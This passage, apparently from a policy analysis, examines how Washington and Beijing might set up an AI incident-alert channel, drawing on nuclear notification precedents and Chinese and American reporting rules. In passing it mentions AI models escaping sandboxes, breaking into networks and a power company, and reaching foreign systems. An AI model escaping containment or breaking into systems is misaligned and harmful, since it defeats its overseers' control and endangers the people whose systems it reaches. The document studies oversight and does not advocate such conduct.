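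Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He evidently sees no conflict between exchanging warnings with a rival and trying to beat it.

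It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so that meeting may have been the exchange. But on November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the dialogue as set for that month. By early December, neither government had announced a separate session or said that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

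### What the two governments have not settled

An official who discovered a breakout in early December would not have known whether it qualified for an alert, whom to contact, or what the other side would do next.

Bessent's September proposal covered national security events, while his November speech referred to serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in might meet either standard, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably meets neither. A model that escaped its sandbox and was caught within the hour might or might not qualify. The two governments also used different terms for the technologies the arrangement covers. The White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence", while China's statement kept "AI", which could include much simpler systems.

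It is just as unclear who would handle these alerts. Fudan University researchers noted after the May summit that the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly handling AI, because they had the steadiest line of communication. Officials who already meet often are more likely to take each other's calls. But tariff negotiators cannot tell whether an escaped model is still running, and they may be tempted to use an alert as a bargaining chip.

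The governments also have not agreed on what a recipient should do with an alert. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some people in China want firmer rules than Washington has offered. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that a verbal promise is not enough for the channel. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would make the channel much more like the treaty that Bessent said he was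 not proposing.

The most detailed American design, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It recommends a permanent body that would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defense channels would handle military AI that acts in the physical world.

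Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude from its history that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

Godek and Elmgren share the Chinese commentary's concern with definitions, but they rely on joint review, whereas 玉渊谭天 wants consequences for silence. Joint review is easier for both governments to accept, but it lets a government hide an incident if it is willing to face some awkward questions later. Gomez and colleagues' framework has the clearest trigger, a developer's loss of control, but it guides one government's decision without binding a rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

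None of these designs makes an alert conditional on stopping work. They differ over how much a government must say, and to whom.

### Confidential reports

The most obvious way to make reporting an incident less damaging is to keep the report confidential. If only a rival government hears about the incident, voters and legislators have nothing to react to, so the argument that disclosure brings pressure is much weaker. California's SB 53 already does something similar for companies. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized annual summary.

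But a government that tells only its rival is still hiding the incident from its own public. If the odds of a pause in training are the same as in the earlier worked example (the first two rows below), and the rival has a 20 percent chance of leaking a confidential notification, the chance that the incident stays secret falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent.

| Who hears of the incident | Chance that the public finds out | Chance of a pause if it does | Length of the pause | Average loss |
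|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 3 months | 0.9 months |
| No one | 50% | 50% | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| The rival only | 60% | 50% | 6 months | 1.8 months |
| The rival and a few legislators | 70% | 30% | 3 months | 0.6 months |

Telling only the rival is the worst choice in the table, because the public would see a cover-up that Beijing knew about before Congress did. The last row assumes that a committee of legislators has a 25 percent chance of leaking the news, but that the public is more forgiving when its representatives knew. The numbers are invented, and a legislature that had approved the secrecy might share the blame rather than reduce it. Still, an official who plans to use the incident channel quietly should consider who at home could later confirm that the government had not buried the matter.

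### Fault, thresholds and technical detail

A clause stating that a notification admits no fault would also weaken the claim about pressure, because it would give victims and foreign governments less to use in a demand for compensation. It might also weaken the claim that rivals carry on regardless, since a government that does not have to blame one careless developer can more easily describe the problem as one that every program may have.

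A no-fault clause can settle what a report means in law, but each government will still describe the report to its own public as it likes. In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing. Chinese media presented the letter as an apology, which American officials insisted it was not.

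Choosing a reporting threshold is harder. A narrow one, such as a model causing serious harm in another country, would keep reports rare and spare a government the embarrassment of reporting every sandbox failure. But it would leave out the near-misses from which a rival could learn most. And if the two countries exchange only one report a year, any report will look like news of a disaster.

American nuclear plants report incidents frequently, and no report by itself obliges other plants to shut down. Plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of many kinds of events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type. Most notices concern a single plant, and although the commission publishes them, few people outside the industry read them. Frequent, routine reports may protect a program better than rare ones, but AI developers have had only a few months to make reporting routine,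 compared with decades for nuclear operators.

Reporting in two stages could reduce what the rival learns. The first message would cover what happened, when, whether the system was still running, which networks it had reached and how to recognize it there. The second would explain the cause once engineers had fixed the fault, and neither would have to describe the model's capabilities. Cybersecurity teams already share the addresses and file signatures that identify an intruder without describing their own defenses.

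Reporting in stages matters because a rival can learn from a report. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials see this as an advantage of talking to China, since the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have a good reason to say as little as possible. But a government that reports in stages can promise to send the cause later and never do so. The recipient could then find an escaped American model on its networks but could not check whether its own models were about to escape in the same way.

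### Duties on both sides

If both countries have to report the same kinds of event, neither looks uniquely careless for reporting one. A shared duty to report also makes hiding an incident less attractive, because a rival that discovers it can complain about a broken agreement as well as a dangerous model.

Each government cannot easily tell whether the other is reporting honestly. Suppose reportable incidents occur at random, on average once every three months in each country. An honest government would still have about a 14 percent chance of going six months with nothing to report. Its rival might mistake that silence for cheating and stop reporting too. The risk is greater for China because its developers publish less about such problems, which would leave Americans with little else to check its silence against. A short monthly statement, even one that reads "no incidents", would help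 somewhat, because a government can excuse an omission more easily than a false statement.

Two states could go further and agree on a pause in advance. After a qualifying alert, each would halt a specified kind of work, such as training models that can run code and use the internet, for a fixed 21 days. This addresses the fears that the rival will carry on and that the time lost will exceed the lead. If both comply, the lead does not change. If the rival ignores the agreement completely, a leader with a three-month lead loses about a quarter of it, which is a setback but a far smaller one than an open-ended halt like the gain-of-function review could cause.

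An automatic pause has serious problems, though. It brings back the disadvantage that the other features are meant to remove, because a developer that reported an incident would certainly lose three weeks. A state short of chips could report a minor fault to make its rival stop, or delay reporting a serious one until its latest training run had finished. Neither state could easily see whether the other had stopped training. Neither government has proposed such a clause, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that Washington would refuse one.

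A duty to search would be more modest. When one country reported a fault, the other would have a fixed time to look for the same fault in its own program and report back. Anthropic did this voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and took a week. A government would need longer, since it would have to gather information from many developers and perhaps a military program. It might not report every fault, but the engineers who discovered one would still have their own reasons to fix it.

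### Reporting rules at home

A government can pass on only what its developers tell it. In October 2026, the US government added two measures: the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure, and voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

The guidance could make a short, targeted halt more likely than a general one. If a report uses the guidance's definition of a control incident, the official who receives it knows what went wrong and can stop only that activity. The separate near-miss category also lets officials take an event seriously without treating it as an emergency.

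A demand for immediate reports could have the opposite effect. In the first hours, nobody knows how far the fault extends, and an official who has to act then will find a broad order safer than a narrow one. OpenAI's halt in July started broad and narrowed over the following weeks. A company has a commercial reason to narrow a halt as it learns more, but an official gets little credit for letting work resume and a lot of blame if something goes wrong afterward.

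In its demand, the task force told developers what they must do, but Washington has announced no limits on how officials may respond. The June order against Anthropic's models shows how sweeping a response can be. Letting an emergency halt lapse after a few days unless officials could name the fault would guard against sweeping responses better than any definition of an incident. By early December the government had not ordered a halt to training under the new arrangements, so both effects remain predictions.

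Chinese rules set tighter deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. Officials may reduce or waive penalties for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly. This is a domestic version of the no-fault clause, except that officials decide whether to apply it. The criteria for a serious incident include losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or a leak of data on at least a million people. A model that escaped its sandbox without doing damage could fall outside the rules, as it could in California.

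A 2023 Chinese rule on generative AI comes closest to requiring a targeted fix. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. The service can otherwise continue. The rule mostly covers content the government wants to suppress, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that had broken into a power company. But it shows that Beijing can demand a report and a repair without closing a whole program.

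Another set of Chinese rules makes the government channel more important. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid researchers from sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a dangerous weakness in a widely used sandbox could therefore warn the company that made it, but might break the law by warning OpenAI. Beijing would have to warn OpenAI itself or allow the laboratory to do so.

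### What nuclear states agreed to report

The closest international precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted on September 26, 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It came into force a month later.

A state must report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. It must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must do so "forthwith", giving the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. The state then sends further information as it becomes available, including the assumed cause, the weather, radiation measurements and the steps taken to protect people nearby. It can mark information as confidential.

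The convention therefore settles most of what Washington and Beijing have left open. It sets a threshold for reporting an accident and lists what a report must contain. Each member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open at all times. A state that reports an accident must answer reasonable requests for more information from the countries affected, but the convention does not require anyone to shut down a reactor.

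The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The duty to notify covers reactors anywhere, including those on warships, as well as fuel plants, waste sites and several other activities. For other accidents, a state "may" notify others. The five recognized nuclear powers, including China, declared that they intended to report weapons accidents voluntarily. The United States and the Soviet Union had already made a somewhat stronger commitment to each other in 1971, when they agreed to give immediate notice of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

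An AI agreement along the same lines would require a government to report when a model got into another country's systems. It would let each government decide whether to report most laboratory breakouts and incidents in military programs, so many useful warnings would be voluntary. It would still be more than exists now, and the nuclear powers accepted even voluntary reporting during the Cold War.

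The duty has not always produced a report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No government admitted to being the source. Scientists who pooled the measurements concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from Mayak, the Russian plant behind the Kyshtym accident, but Russia denied that a new accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a government that had accepted responsibility could have argued that the convention did not apply. If the threshold for reporting AI incidents were based on harm abroad, a reluctant government could make the same argument.

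A convention also cannot protect a state from public pressure to pause. Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, and by May 2012 it had shut down all its working reactors. Germany, which had had no accident, permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors within months. Japan could not have hidden exploding reactor buildings, so its report was hardly the cause of these shutdowns. An agreement like this would remove only the obligation to pause, and if an AI incident frightens people as much as Fukushima did, they may demand a pause anyway.

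### Will anyone answer?

One objection to a direct line is that Washington and Beijing already have several and often fail to use them. They agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and opened one between their defense ministries in 2008.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin took President Clinton's call a week later |
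| 2001 | The Hainan collision | The US ambassador could not reach senior officials for hours |
| 2020–21 | Chinese fears of an American attack | The two countries' top generals spoke twice |
| 2022 | The House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan | Beijing canceled several sets of military talks |
| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defense minister declined a call |
| 2024 | China test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific | Beijing gave Washington some notice beforehand |

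The talks canceled in 2022 included those under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren use as their model. The maritime talks did not resume until April 2024, after Biden and Xi had met in person. A dispute over Taiwan could stop a standing dialogue on AI in the same way, just when a misunderstood AI incident would be most dangerous.

In most of the failures, Washington was calling to explain an American action or ask about a Chinese one, and Beijing stayed silent to show anger or gain time. An AI alert is different because the caller is admitting a problem of its own, and the recipient wants the information, especially if an escaped model may be on its networks. Beijing's notice of its 2024 missile test suggests that it will also send a message when it sees an interest in doing so. An unannounced missile could have looked like an attack, and Beijing would have the same reason to give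 warning if a Chinese model broke into American military systems.

A government can also send an alert without holding a conversation. The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried typed messages, not calls. Since 1988, the two countries have run centers that exchange routine notices about missiles. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under an older agreement. These narrow, written, regular notices survived the war in Ukraine, which ended much other cooperation. Even if Beijing ignored a written AI alert at first, officials there could read it later, and the sender could prove that it had given a warning.

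Practice beforehand would improve the chances of a quick reply. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. At the September summit, the two sides took a step in that direction by agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the reporter that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship. The incident channel could likewise carry test messages long before anyone had an incident to report. On November 23, Brookings held a discussion of how the two countries were proceeding, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A monthly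 test message would be one of the easier next steps, and it would show outsiders whether the channel worked.
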